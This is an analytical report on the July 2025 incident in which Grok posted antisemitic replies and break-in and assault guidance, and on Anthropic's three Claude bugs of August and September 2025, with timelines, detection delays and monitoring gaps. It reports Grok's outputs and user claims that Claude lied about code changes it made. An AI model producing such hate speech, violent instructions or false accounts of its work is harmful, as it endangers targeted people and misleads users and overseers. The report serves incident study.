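On 8 July 2025, less than eight weeks after the South Africa episode, Grok posted antisemitic remarks and praise of Hitler in replies on X. It also called itself "MechaHitler", a name that NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) traced to a character in the video game Wolfenstein. When a user asked how to break into the home of Will Stancil, a Minnesota lawyer, Grok gave instructions and then answered questions about assaulting Stancil. Stancil said there were hundreds of such posts, according to Saeedy's *Why xAI's Grok Went Rogue* (2025).

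xAI switched the bot off that afternoon. Late on Friday 11 July it apologised and published an account of the failure, which was much more detailed than the one it had given in May.

### xAI's timeline

xAI (2025) blamed "an update to a code path upstream of the @grok bot", which presumably means code that prepares a post and its instructions before the model receives them. The update went live at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, or 06:00 UTC on the 8th. By xAI's account it had an unintended side effect: it added a block of "deprecated" instructions, ones the company no longer meant to use, to those Grok already had. Staff "observed undesired responses" on the morning of 8 July and immediately began investigating. At about 3:13 p.m. Pacific, or 22:13 UTC, xAI disabled the bot on X.

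By these times, the update was live for 16 hours and 13 minutes, which xAI rounded to 16 hours. Press reports are consistent with the end time of 3:13 p.m. in California, which was 6:13 p.m. in New York. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) and Saeedy both put the shutdown in the evening. Grok still answered requests after that, but only with images, according to *Grok stops posting text after flood of antisemitism and Hitler praise*.

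People could still read the old replies after the shutdown. Nearly three hours later, at 01:08 UTC, Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025) quoted xAI as saying it was "actively working to remove" them.

### How long did staff know?

xAI gave the onset to the hour and the shutdown to the minute, but for the moment its staff noticed the fault it gave only "the morning". Taken literally, that means any time between midnight and noon.

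| If staff noticed at (Pacific time) | Detection delay | From notice to shutdown | Share of the exposure after notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midnight | 1 h | 15 h 13 min | 94% |
| 6 a.m. | 7 h | 9 h 13 min | 57% |
| 9 a.m. | 10 h | 6 h 13 min | 38% |
| Noon | 13 h | 3 h 13 min | 20% |

So the company left the bot running for more than three hours after it knew about the problem, and perhaps for much longer. If staff noticed before about 7:06 a.m., more than half of the 16 hours passed after they knew.

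Those later hours probably caused a disproportionate share of the harm. At 7:53 a.m. Pacific, nearly nine hours after the update, *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported complaints about conservative bias, such as an answer that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental". It did not mention Hitler. Because an article takes time to write and edit, this omission is only weak evidence that the worst replies had not begun. But Saeedy also describes the posts as increasingly incendiary until the shutdown, and xAI said it disabled the bot "due to increased abusive usage". Both suggest that the problem worsened during the day.

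xAI did not explain why it left the bot on while it investigated. A rollback would have required staff to know which change was at fault, and xAI wrote that its investigation only "later determined" that the code update was responsible. Switching the bot off required no diagnosis at all. When xAI finally did that, the reason it gave was the way people were using Grok, rather than anything it had discovered about the cause.

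Staff may also have suspected the wrong change at first. xAI had rewritten Grok's published prompt two days earlier, and on Tuesday night it deleted the prompt's line telling Grok not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims. xAI's final account doesn't blame that line. The deletion could have been a precaution or a response to the bad press. But if staff did spend the day on the published prompt, they were searching text that did not contain the faulty instructions.

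### How xAI found the lines it blamed

The update had added 11 instructions. To find out which ones contributed to the bad replies, xAI ran what it called "multiple ablations and experiments". In an ablation, engineers remove one part of a system and test the system again. If the bad replies stop when they remove a line, that line was contributing to them.

xAI blamed three of the 11 lines. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in its response. The third told it to reply "just like a human" and keep the reply engaging, without repeating what the post had already said. According to xAI, these lines led Grok to put being engaging ahead of its "core values" and to reinforce whatever leanings users had already shown in a thread, including hate speech.

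The method is sound in principle, but it can mislead when lines interact. If either of two lines is enough to cause the bad replies, removing only one changes nothing because the other is still there, so neither appears to be a cause. Testing every combination of 11 lines would take 2,048 versions of the prompt. xAI did not say how many versions it tried, or whether any of the three lines could have caused the fault alone.

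Chance also makes the cause of a fault harder to identify. If 5% of Grok's replies to a hostile thread were bad, an engineer who removed a harmless line and read 20 new replies would have a 36% chance of seeing no bad ones, and might wrongly conclude that the line had caused the fault. The engineer would have to read 59 replies to bring that chance below 5%. Diagnosing an intermittent fault can therefore easily take hours, which is a good reason to switch the bot off first.

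Before xAI published its findings, outsiders mostly discussed the "politically incorrect" line, the one they could see. In *No, Grok, No*, the blogger thezvi did not believe that the line alone could have caused the behaviour, and was very confident that adding it to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini would have caused nothing similar. He thought the most likely explanation was extra training of the model. xAI's findings match his view of the line but rule out training, since they describe the fault as independent of the underlying model. Reports thezvi collected support xAI on this point, as they indicated that the private version of Grok, which people use in a separate tab, was behaving normally while the public bot was not. If the two shared a model, bad training would probably have affected both.

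Some independent evidence also supports the word "deprecated". One of the 11 lines told Grok that it was "extremely skeptical" and should not blindly defer to mainstream authority or media. Saeedy quotes the same words from the prompt that xAI put on GitHub on 16 May and had completely rewritten by July, so that line was old. xAI did not include it among the three lines it blamed.

### Did the trouble start earlier?

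Users and journalists were complaining about Grok well before the code change at 11 p.m. California time on 7 July. On Friday 4 July, Musk wrote that xAI had "improved @Grok significantly" and that users should notice a difference. On Sunday 6 July, at least 23 hours before the code change, Ha (2025) reported in *‘Improved’ Grok criticizes Democrats and Hollywood’s ‘Jewish executives’* that Grok was repeating an antisemitic stereotype about who controls the film industry. Gizmodo also reported strange behaviour that day, according to The Algemeiner's *Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot Promoted Antisemitic Conspiracy Trope After New Upgrade*. MobileSyrup reproduced a Grok post dated 7 July that mentioned the "heated debate" over its comments on Hollywood.

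xAI's public record on GitHub gives another possible start. According to *xAI updated Grok to be more ‘politically incorrect’*, the company published new prompt lines on Sunday 6 July at 7:01 p.m. Eastern, or 23:01 UTC. They told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased, and not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were "well substantiated". A user whom thezvi quotes noted that the same rewrite had removed lines about being cautious with posts on X and search results. Lucas Hansen, a programmer who co-founded the AI-information nonprofit CivAI, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the prompt had changed on Monday. Both dates may be right, because eWeek counted several updates between Sunday and Tuesday. Saeedy found from the GitHub logs that xAI removed the "politically incorrect" line on Tuesday night, so it was in the public prompt for about two days.

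The table gives the delays for each possible start, with xAI's "morning of July 8" as the moment of notice and 22:13 UTC on 8 July as the end. Musk's Friday morning is assumed to be in California time.

| Possible start | Time in UTC | Detection delay | Exposure time |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI's code update | 8 July, 06:00 | 1 to 13 h | 16 h 13 min |
| New prompt lines appear on GitHub | 6 July, 23:01 | 32 to 44 h | 47 h 12 min |
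| Musk announces an improved Grok | 4 July, 07:00 to 19:00 | 84 to 108 h | 99 to 111 h |

The two longer detection delays may be overestimates, since somebody at xAI could easily have read the weekend's press reports. A GitHub entry records when xAI published a prompt, which may not be when Grok started using it. The replies about Hollywood appeared before Sunday evening, so the new lines could have caused them only if xAI was using those lines before publishing them. Another user quoted by thezvi noticed that Grok's political answers had shifted while the public prompt stayed the same. xAI might have published late or changed something else.

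Grok probably changed twice, first through a deliberate push to the right over the holiday weekend and then through the accident on Monday night. The deliberate change had a measurable effect. In June, Grok had told a user that right-wing political violence was more frequent and deadly than left-wing violence, an answer Musk called a "major fail". The New York Times later tested Grok under the 6 July instructions, and The Decoder reports that it associated the left with more violent incidents. xAI never described this shift as a fault. After the incident, it restored the "politically incorrect" line in a stricter form, requiring "empirical evidence, rather than anecdotal claims", according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*.

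The weekend's changes could have made Grok worse whether or not xAI intended them. eWeek found a June post in which Grok called claims of "Jewish control" of the media antisemitic, yet in July Grok was repeating a version of them. But the Hollywood replies came after leading questions and attributed many of the claims to critics. Grok was also not consistently partisan that weekend, since it blamed cuts by Musk and Trump for deaths in the Texas floods. A few widely shared replies aren't enough to measure how much more often Grok was going wrong than in June.

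Sixteen hours and 13 minutes is a reasonable figure for how long the accidental instructions were live, but Grok's antisemitic replies continued for at least 47 hours. The weekend's changes may have made the accident harder to notice, because staff who expected Grok to become more combative could have mistaken the first bad replies on Monday night for an intended result of those changes.

### Who noticed, and who was to blame?

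xAI's statements during the week gave different impressions of who had found the problem. The first, on Tuesday 8 July, said the company had acted "since being made aware of the content" and credited "the millions of users on X" with helping it to identify problems quickly. This sounds as though outsiders raised the alarm. In the later account, xAI wrote that "we observed" the bad responses. The two are compatible, since staff could have looked at the replies after users complained. But the later wording doesn't establish that xAI's own monitoring found the fault, and the earlier wording, written within hours of the shutdown, suggests that it didn't.

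The stated cause also changed. On Tuesday, xAI wrote about updating the model "where training could be improved". Axios' *Musk breaks silence on Grok's Nazi bender* (2025) reported that on Wednesday Musk wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and too eager to "be manipulated". By the end of the week, xAI had blamed old instructions and said the model was not at fault.

Historian Angus Johnston rejected the idea that users had manipulated Grok, calling the explanations from xAI and Musk "easily falsified", according to TechCrunch's *xAI and Grok apologize for ‘horrific behavior’* (2025). He wrote that in one of the most widely shared examples, Grok introduced antisemitism into a thread where nobody had posted anything bigoted before, and continued after several users objected. CBS News reports that users also told Grok it had misidentified a person and seemed to be relying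 on far-right troll accounts. Grok posted several replies acknowledging the mistake but kept making antisemitic comments.

Johnston's example is strong evidence against Musk's claim that users led Grok to make offensive replies, but weaker evidence against xAI's full account. xAI said that Grok had picked up hate speech from earlier posts in the same thread, which cannot explain Johnston's example because that thread had none. But xAI also said that the old instructions made Grok "susceptible to existing X user posts", which could include posts it had found elsewhere on X. An instruction to be engaging and unafraid to offend could also produce an offensive reply to a harmless post.

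It is harder to explain why Grok carried on when people objected, since a bot that reflects the tone of a thread should have softened. It may also have been following its own earlier replies. thezvi suggests that once Grok had begun to write this way, it kept predicting what such a writer would say next. He also warns that a message to Grok can contain invisible instructions, so a screenshot doesn't prove that nobody provoked it. This applies to Johnston's example too, although hidden text alone would not explain why Grok was so easy to provoke that day.

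The requests about Stancil fit Musk's description better, because users asked for the content Grok produced. But "abusive usage" doesn't fully explain even those cases, since people try to provoke chatbots every day and xAI's tests supposedly covered the range of personas on X.

### What had happened to the monitoring promised in May?

xAI's July account doesn't mention the round-the-clock team it had promised. It says only that "technical staff" monitor Grok's performance and behaviour, and that feedback from users is "a significant help". A night shift could have caught the fault soon after 11 p.m., and "morning" does not quite exclude that. But a company that had caught it at half past midnight would have had every reason to say so.

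The July fault was probably harder to catch overnight than the May one. In May, Grok gave off-topic answers that almost any sample of replies would have revealed. If xAI is right, the bad replies in July depended heavily on what people had posted, so a tester who asked about baseball might have seen nothing wrong.

The other two promises from May did not help much either. The extra review covered edits to the prompt, but xAI said that in July a code change altered the instructions without anyone deciding to edit them. xAI also said it thoroughly tests each new model it connects to the bot, including by red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour, but it did not say whether the code update had gone through the same tests.

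Publishing the prompts on GitHub was a clearer failure. Gruber (2025) quoted a note saying that the line about not being afraid to offend appears nowhere in the history of xAI's published prompts. xAI may have used the line only before it began publishing prompts in May, or may have used it later without publishing it. Either way, anyone who checked GitHub on 8 July saw different instructions from the ones Grok was following. The note called xAI's manual process for updating the public copy inadequate and recommended an automatic one. Automation would help only if it copied the final text that reaches the model, because the faulty lines were added at a later stage. Comparing that final text with the approved version would also have revealed the 11 extra lines immediately, before Grok had posted anything offensive.

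xAI said it had deleted the old instructions and restructured the system. It also recreated the posts and threads that had set Grok off and tested the repaired bot on them, which gave it a direct check on the fault it had just fixed. Finally, it added "observability systems and pre-release processes", but it did not describe them, so outsiders cannot judge whether they would catch the next fault sooner.

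By 15 July xAI was dealing with another problem in Grok 4, which it had released the week before. When users asked the model for its surname, it searched the internet and found the viral "MechaHitler" posts (Willison, 2025). xAI changed the prompt again, published the change and said that it was "actively monitoring".

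## What were the three Claude bugs of August and September 2025, and how long did each run?

In August 2025, a month after Grok's antisemitic replies, some Claude users began to complain that its answers had got worse. Most of the answers were still sensible, few were as obviously broken as Grok's had been, and many users noticed no change. In its 17 September postmortem, Anthropic blamed three bugs with separate causes, which overlapped from late August.

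A routing error began on 5 August and sent some requests to servers meant for a different job. A corruption bug began on 25 August and put stray characters into some answers. On 25 or 26 August, Anthropic released code that triggered a compiler bug, which sometimes removed the most likely next word before the software could pick it.

The bugs affected different versions of Claude. Anthropic sells the model in three sizes, Opus (the largest), Sonnet and Haiku (the smallest), with a number for the generation. The bugs mostly affected customers who used Anthropic's own apps and API, rather than those who used a cloud platform such as Amazon's Bedrock or Google's Vertex AI.

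### Short requests on long-context servers

A context window is the amount of text, measured in tokens, that a model can take into account at once. In August 2025 Anthropic was about to raise Sonnet 4's limit from 200,000 tokens to 1 million. AWS's *Anthropic’s Claude Sonnet 4 in Amazon Bedrock Expanded Context Window* (2025) promoted the larger window for jobs such as comparing hundreds of documents in one request. On 5 August, some short requests began going by mistake to the separate servers Anthropic had set up for the larger window.

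Anthropic wrote that the misrouted requests got worse answers but did not explain why. The cause may be the way the model was adapted to handle longer texts. A common method rescales the numbers that represent each token's position, which can make the model slightly worse at short texts. Anthropic has not said whether it used that method or how much worse the answers were.

The error affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On 29 August a routine change to Anthropic's load balancing caused many more short requests to be misrouted, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. Anthropic has not published the shares for other hours, but most of the misrouting probably happened in the last six days, from 29 August to 4 September. If traffic was steady, this is true as long as the average share in those days was above 3.2%, because the share was about 0.8% over the previous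 24 days.

The harm was also unevenly spread because Anthropic's routing is "sticky", meaning that follow-up requests are likely to go to the server that answered the first one. Suppose 1,000 people send 50 requests each, and 0.8% of those requests (400) go to the wrong servers. If each request were routed independently, about 331 people would get at least one bad answer, and most of them would get exactly one. If routing were perfectly sticky, eight people would get 50 bad answers each and everybody else would get none.

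Anthropic reported that about 30% of the people who used Claude Code, its programming tool, during the period had at least one message misrouted. That figure does not distinguish someone who got one poor answer in a month from someone who got poor answers all day, and Anthropic did not publish a breakdown.

On Bedrock, at most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests were misrouted. Anthropic dates the problem there from 12 August. AWS News Feed's *Anthropic’s Claude Sonnet 4 in Amazon Bedrock Expanded Context Window* (2025) gives the same date for the larger window's release on Bedrock. The match makes sense, since the bug could misroute requests only once there were long-context servers to receive them. On Vertex AI, the share was below 0.0004%, or one request in 250,000.

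Anthropic's start date of 5 August has little outside support. Users began complaining in early August, which fits, but many of those complaints may have been about something else, because only 0.8% of requests were misrouted. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes Todd Underwood, Anthropic's head of reliability, as writing that the company had "capacity and reliability problems throughout much of July and August" before these bugs.

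The bug's end date is uncertain. In a status notice of 9 September, Anthropic dated the bug from 5 August to 4 September and wrote that a fix "has been rolled out". According to the postmortem, the company began deploying the fix on 4 September and finished rolling it out to its own platform and Vertex AI by 16 September, and to Bedrock by 18 September. The postmortem also dates the misrouting on Vertex AI up to 16 September, so at least some requests were still going to the wrong servers a week after the notice. Most users may well have been safe from 4 September, with a few servers waiting for the fix. Users of Anthropic's own platform were therefore exposed for between 30 and 42 days.

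### Stray characters in the answers

On 25 August Anthropic deployed a faulty configuration to the servers that run its API on TPUs, Google's AI chips. An optimisation meant to speed up the servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that rarely belonged in the answer. The reply to a question in English might have a Thai greeting in the middle. Other replies contained Chinese characters, or code with obvious syntax errors.

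ChatGPT's gibberish in February 2024 had a similar cause, an optimisation that led to wrong tokens on some hardware. Claude's errors were much milder. A reader can skip a stray Thai word in an otherwise sensible paragraph, although one stray character can stop a program from running.

According to Anthropic, the bug affected Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 from 25 to 28 August, and Sonnet 4 from 25 August to 2 September, when the company rolled the change back. It did not affect Bedrock or Vertex AI. Anthropic did not say what share of requests the bug affected.

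A status notice that Anthropic posted on 29 August gives more exact times. IsDown, a service that tracks status pages, kept a copy titled *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* (2025). Anthropic wrote that Opus 4.1 had given worse answers to some requests from 17:30 UTC on 25 August to 02:00 UTC on 28 August. The blogger Willison quoted the notice in a post of the same title and calculated the duration as 56.5 hours. Anthropic blamed "a rollout of our inference stack", which it had since reversed for Opus 4.1.

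The notice almost certainly describes the corruption bug, though Anthropic never said so explicitly. The dates and models match those in the postmortem. The other two bugs can't explain the trouble with Opus 4.1, since Anthropic linked the routing error only to Sonnet 4 and the compiler bug only to Haiku 3.5, Opus 3 and possibly Sonnet 4. Most of the symptoms fit too. Anthropic warned of "malformed responses" and of problems with tool calling, in which Claude writes a command in a strict format for another program to carry out. A stray character could easily spoil such a command. The notice also mentions "lower intelligence", which is too vague to count for or against the match. Otherwise, Anthropic had a fourth bug in the same two models on the same days and left it out of the postmortem.

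If the match is right, the two accounts disagree about Opus 4. According to the postmortem, the bug ended on 28 August for both Opus models. But in the notice, which IsDown timed at 17:02 on 29 August, Anthropic wrote that it was still "in the process of rolling it back" for Opus 4. The company closed the incident at 02:12 the next morning. IsDown does not state a time zone, but if both times are in UTC and the bug reached both models together, Opus 4 users were exposed for 95.5 to 104.7 hours. The notice is the better evidence because Anthropic wrote it during the rollback and had no reason to describe a finished rollback as unfinished.

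The postmortem also states that Anthropic identified the problem and rolled it back on 2 September, and doesn't mention an earlier rollback. Yet the company had removed the faulty update from Opus 4.1 five days earlier. It may have withdrawn the whole update from the Opus models without working out which part was at fault or suspecting that Sonnet 4 had the same problem. Sonnet 4 users had the bug for five more days after Anthropic removed it from its most capable model.

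### How the likeliest word disappeared

One of the three bugs involved XLA, the compiler that translates programs into instructions for Google's TPU chips. The fault occurred in the step where the software ranks possible next tokens.

Claude's software needs this ranking for top-p sampling, which excludes unlikely tokens before the next token is chosen at random. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019), which introduced the method as "nucleus sampling", found that it usually leaves between one and a thousand candidates. The software must find these candidates in the model's entire vocabulary for every token it writes.

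Ranking is slow on these chips, which specialise in multiplying large tables of numbers. *Faster Approx. Top-K* (Samaga, Yerram and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from another part of a language model. Finding the largest 2% of a set of values on a TPU took 27 times as long as the multiplication that produced them, or nine times as long with an approximate method. Anthropic used an approximate method of this kind, called approximate top-k.

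The method deals the tokens into buckets, keeps the likeliest token in each bucket, and sorts only those winners. Suppose the text so far is "The cat sat on the" and the software wants the top three of six candidates:

| Bucket | Tokens and probabilities | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "mat" 0.60, "bed" 0.05 | "mat" |
| 2 | "floor" 0.20, "sofa" 0.10 | "floor" |
| 3 | "roof" 0.03, "moon" 0.02 | "roof" |

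The true top three are "mat", "floor" and "sofa", but the method returns "roof" instead of "sofa", because "sofa" shares a bucket with a likelier token. With more buckets, such collisions become rare. To find an average share $r$ of the true top $k$ tokens, the method needs roughly

$$B \approx \frac{k-1}{1-r}$$

buckets. JAX, the Google software library whose version of the method Anthropic's postmortem links to, sets $r$ at 0.95 unless the programmer chooses otherwise. For the top 1,000 tokens that means about 20,000 buckets, so the two likeliest tokens would share a bucket at most about once in 20,000 draws. The likeliest token of all should never be lost, since it wins whichever bucket it lands in.

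The compiler bug broke that guarantee. If "mat" disappears from the example above, only "floor" and "roof" remain, and the software will choose "floor" 87% of the time. Nobody would notice an error in a sentence about a cat on the floor, but in a date or a line of code, the second most likely token is often wrong.

### A workaround that hid the defect

Anthropic had seen a similar symptom eight months earlier. In December 2024 it found that Claude, when running on TPUs at temperature zero, occasionally dropped the most probable token, which it should always choose at that setting. Engineers added a workaround and later traced the problem to different steps storing numbers at different levels of precision.

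Claude's software computed the probabilities in bf16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant decimal digits. For example, a 32-bit format can store 1.00390625 exactly but bf16 cannot, according to the documentation for PyTorch, a machine-learning library. The part of the TPU that handles the ranking works natively in 32 bits, so XLA may run some steps at that higher precision to save time. Google's source code allows this by default.

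Suppose, in another invented example, that "mat" has a probability of 0.4010 and "floor" has 0.4005. In 32 bits "mat" is more likely, but in bf16 both round to about 0.4004 and tie. If a 16-bit step can keep only one token, it might keep "floor" and discard "mat". A 32-bit step then correctly identifies "mat" as the most likely token, but "mat" is no longer among the candidates.

On 11 August 2025 Anthropic's engineers added to their code a short program that reproduced the mismatch and showed that XLA was working as designed. Later that month they deployed a rewrite of the sampling code that fixed the mismatch, and removed the December workaround, which they thought was no longer needed. But the workaround had also been hiding a separate defect in how XLA compiled the approximate top-k method. Without the workaround, the method sometimes returned completely wrong results.

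The defect appeared only with certain model configurations and batch sizes (a batch is a group of requests that the chip processes together). The same prompt could therefore succeed or fail depending on how many other people were using Claude at the time. According to Anthropic, turning on debugging tools could also change the results. The same code worked correctly on ordinary processors.

The defect may have been in the compiler for months, but users were exposed to it only once Anthropic removed the workaround. While investigating, the engineers found that an exact ranking was no longer much slower than the approximate one, so they switched to the exact one. Willison (2025), in *Anthropic*, pointed out that the code samples in the postmortem show that the software serving Claude uses Python and JAX. Companies rarely release such specific information about a hosted model.

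### Which models, and on which dates?

Anthropic has confirmed the compiler bug only in Haiku 3.5. On 9 September it said the bug had also affected Sonnet 4, and on 12 September it added Opus 3. By 17 September it said only that the bug "could have impacted" some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3. Users had reported problems with Opus 3 that were consistent with the bug. Anthropic's engineers could not reproduce it on Sonnet 4 but rolled back the change there as a precaution.

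The compiler bug probably began on 26 August, though one summary in the postmortem gives the 25th. The detailed technical account and the status notice of 9 September both give the 26th. The postmortem's timeline also attributes the two later bugs to deployments "on August 25 and 26", which fits better if the corruption bug came on the 25th and the compiler bug on the 26th.

The accounts also differ by a day on when the bug ended. The postmortem dates the rollback for Haiku 3.5 to 4 September, while the status notice has the bug lasting until 5 September. Time zones might explain both differences, since anything Anthropic did after 5 p.m. in California, where it has its headquarters, happened the next day in UTC. Or the later end date might refer to Sonnet 4, for which the postmortem gives no date. Either way, Haiku 3.5 users were exposed for between nine and 11 days, less than the "almost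 two weeks" that InfoQ reported.

The table gives the exposure time for each bug and model. The records give only dates for all models except Opus 4.1 and Opus 4, so the other figures could each be off by up to a day.

| Bug | Model | Start | End | Exposure time | Share of requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | Sonnet 4, Anthropic's own platform | 5 August | 4 to 16 September | 30 to 42 days | 0.8%, rising to 16% in the worst hour |
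| Routing | Sonnet 4, Bedrock | 12 August | By 18 September | Up to 37 days | At most 0.18% |
| Routing | Sonnet 4, Vertex AI | 27 August | 16 September | 20 days | Below 0.0004% |
| Corruption | Opus 4.1 | 25 August, 17:30 UTC | 28 August, 02:00 UTC | 56.5 hours | Not published |
| Corruption | Opus 4 | 25 August | 28 August (postmortem) or 29 to 30 August (notice) | 3 days, or 4.0 to 4.4 days | Not published |
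| Corruption | Sonnet 4 | 25 August | 2 September | 8 days | Not published |
| Compiler | Haiku 3.5 | 25 or 26 August | 4 or 5 September | 9 to 11 days | Not published |
| Compiler | Opus 3 (suspected) | 25 or 26 August | 12 September | 17 to 18 days | Not published |
| Compiler | Sonnet 4 (never reproduced) | 25 or 26 August | 5 September (notice) | 10 to 11 days, if at all | Not published |

The bug that ran longest was not necessarily the most harmful. For more than three weeks, the routing error affected fewer than 1% of requests, and an Opus 4.1 user could have been worse off during the 56.5 hours of the corruption bug. Nobody outside Anthropic can compare the damage, because the shares of traffic affected by the other two bugs are not public.

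Sonnet 4 was the worst affected model. From 26 August to 2 September, people using it on Anthropic's platform were exposed to both the routing error and the corruption bug, and perhaps to the compiler bug as well. The worst hour of misrouting also fell in that week. Someone who got a bad answer from Sonnet 4 on 31 August could not have known which bug caused it, and another person with the same complaint may have encountered a different bug.

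### What Anthropic told users

Anthropic announced the bugs piecemeal on its status page. The times below are in UTC, assuming that IsDown's times for the August notice are too.

| Time | Announcement |
|---|---|
| 29 August, 17:02 | An update made Opus 4.1 worse until 28 August, and Anthropic is rolling it back for Opus 4 |
| 30 August, 02:12 | Anthropic closes that incident |
| 9 September, 00:15 | Anthropic has fixed two more bugs (routing and compiler) and is still looking into reports about Opus 4.1 |
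| 12 September, 18:30 | The compiler bug also affected Opus 3 |
| 12 September, 18:40 | Anthropic has found the causes and sees no continuing problems |
| 17 September, 20:38 | Anthropic closes the incident and publishes the postmortem |

Anthropic acknowledged the corruption bug 39 hours after containing it in Opus 4.1. It acknowledged the compiler bug about two weeks after it began, and the routing error after nearly five weeks. Anthropic posted ordinary failures to the same status page much faster. On 4 September, the day Anthropic deployed its routing fix, Opus 4.1 began returning errors at 14:30 UTC. The first entry in Anthropic's *Elevated errors on Claude 4.1 Opus* (2025) appeared at 14:51, and errors were back to their normal level by 15:15.

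The notice of 9 September made the routing error sound smaller than it was. Anthropic wrote that the bug had affected "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests and that its impact had grown from 29 August. Willison (2025) repeated the phrase in *Anthropic status* and noted that the bug had lasted almost a month. Users did not learn that the share had reached 16% until the postmortem came out eight days after the notice. The notice also left out the corruption bug in Sonnet 4, although Anthropic had rolled it back a week earlier.

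Anthropic never said how many reports about Opus 4.1 it was still investigating on 9 September, or what it concluded about them. The only bug the postmortem describes in that model had ended on 28 August. Some of the reports may have been late complaints about that bug or about the errors of 4 September, and others may have reflected the ordinary variation that makes any chatbot seem worse on some days.

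## Why did Anthropic's tests and its users' complaints not expose the bugs sooner?

Users complained about Claude from early August 2025, but Anthropic wrote in its postmortem that the first reports were hard to tell from normal variation in user feedback. It opened an investigation only in late August, after the reports had become more frequent and kept coming. Its own tests had not picked up the decline that users described.

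The exact date the investigation began is unknown. In its status entry of 9 September, Anthropic wrote that it had opened an incident "last week", which suggests early September rather than August. Staff may have started looking informally a few days earlier. The table shows how long detection could have taken for each bug.

| Bug and model | When staff knew at the latest | Detection delay |
|---|---|---|
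| Routing, Sonnet 4 | 4 September, when they deployed a fix | 16 to 30 days |
| Corruption, Opus 4.1 | 29 August, 17:02 UTC, when they posted a notice | At most 95.5 hours |
| Corruption, Sonnet 4 | 2 September, when they rolled it back | At most 8 days |
| Compiler, Haiku 3.5 | 4 September, when they rolled it back | At most 10 days |
| Compiler, Opus 3 (suspected) | 12 September, when they rolled it back | At most 18 days |

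The lower figure for the routing error assumes that "late August" means 21 August or later. Anthropic never said why it reversed the Opus 4.1 update on 28 August. If it did so because it had noticed worse answers, the delay was at most 56.5 hours.

### What users reported

According to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms technical bugs after weeks of complaints about declining Claude code quality* (2025), complaints accumulated mainly from late August. A Reddit user wrote that Claude had "ignored its own plan and messed up the code", and others said it lied about the changes it had made. The Decoder's own developers had trouble too. Any of the three bugs could have caused such symptoms, but coding models also make these mistakes even without such bugs.

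The routing error, the only one of the three bugs running in early August, probably explains few of the first complaints. If 5% of Sonnet 4's answers normally disappoint people and misrouted answers disappoint twice as often, then at the early misrouting rate of 0.8%, 800 of every 100,000 answers would come from the wrong servers and 80 of those would disappoint, compared with 4,960 from the right servers. Misrouted answers would then make up less than 2% of the bad answers. Even if every misrouted answer were bad, the share would be only about 14%. In the worst hour, on 31 August, Anthropic misrouted 16% of requests, and the share would be 28% if misrouted answers disappointed twice as often.

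The most specific complaints appeared on the forum Hacker News in early and mid-September. Several people replied to mh-, a heavy user who wrote that Claude had felt "like magic" in early summer but had since become a hindrance. Others wrote in *Incident Report for Anthropic* (2025), a thread about the status entry of 9 September. About a week later, vintagedave asked in *Ask HN* whether anyone else found Claude Code harder to work with.

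| User | Complaint | Do the bugs explain it? |
|---|---|---|
| data-ottawa | In early August Claude stopped recognising a database tool unless told about it | Possibly the routing error |
| metadat | Has given most work to OpenAI's GPT-5 since mid-August | There is no symptom to match |
| idonotknowwhy | Opus 4.1 made two typos in early September | The symptom fits the corruption bug, but that bug had already ended in Opus 4.1 |
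| mh- | Opus 4.1 often ignores a request to search the web | Only for 25 to 28 August, when Opus 4.1 had trouble using tools |
| OtomotO | Claude writes new code, discards it and returns the old version | Probably not; another user suspected the app |
| yumraj | Claude Code is much slower and often pauses | No, though a shortage of capacity might |
| vintagedave | Claude Code ignores stored instructions | At most the tail of the routing error |

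None of the seven mentions Thai or Chinese characters, the most recognisable symptom. Only data-ottawa describes a fault in early August, and did so from memory a month later. mh- first wrote that both Sonnet and Opus had declined, but later reported using neither of the models Anthropic had named, one of which was Sonnet 4.

Some complaints were about suspected model swaps, which none of the three bugs involved. In *Is anyone else experiencing major quality issues with Claude models lately?*, a thread on the forum of the code editor Cursor, a user suspected that the service was secretly supplying Claude 3.5 instead of Claude 4, because the model named Joe Biden as president. Another user got a similar result on Amazon's Bedrock, where Sonnet 4 identified itself as version 3.5. A model can be wrong about its own version, so this is poor evidence of a swap.

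Ordinary outages added to the confusion. Opus 4.1 returned errors on 27 August, during the corruption bug (IsDown, *Elevated errors on Claude Opus 4.1*, 2025). Sonnet 4 returned errors on 30 August, one day before the worst hour of misrouting (IsDown, *Elevated errors on Claude Sonnet 4.0*, 2025), and again on 4 September (Anthropic, *Elevated errors on Claude Sonnet 4.0*, 2025). Users who got poor results on those days might have blamed a less intelligent model for problems partly caused by an overloaded or broken server.

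Some people who got bad answers never complained. A user in the *Incident Report* thread pointed out that newcomers who tried Claude in August and were unimpressed would have left without knowing that it was normally better.

### Why the tests missed the bugs

Anthropic normally checks its models with benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance metrics. Engineers also spot-check the model and release changes to a small canary group first. The company admitted that the evaluations "simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting".

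One reason Anthropic gave is that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. For example, a benchmark might have Claude write a program and then grade the finished code. If a bug makes Claude misspell a variable, the program crashes, but Claude can read the error message, correct the spelling and get full marks. A user with the same task would wait longer and pay for more tokens, and a user whose version of Claude could not run the code would get a broken program.

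Anthropic also said it had relied too heavily on "noisy" evaluations, whose scores vary by chance. If it had run a 500-question benchmark through the public service in early August, about four questions would have gone to the wrong servers. Failing all four would have lowered the score by less than one percentage point, and the score can easily move that much between runs because Claude chooses its words partly at random.

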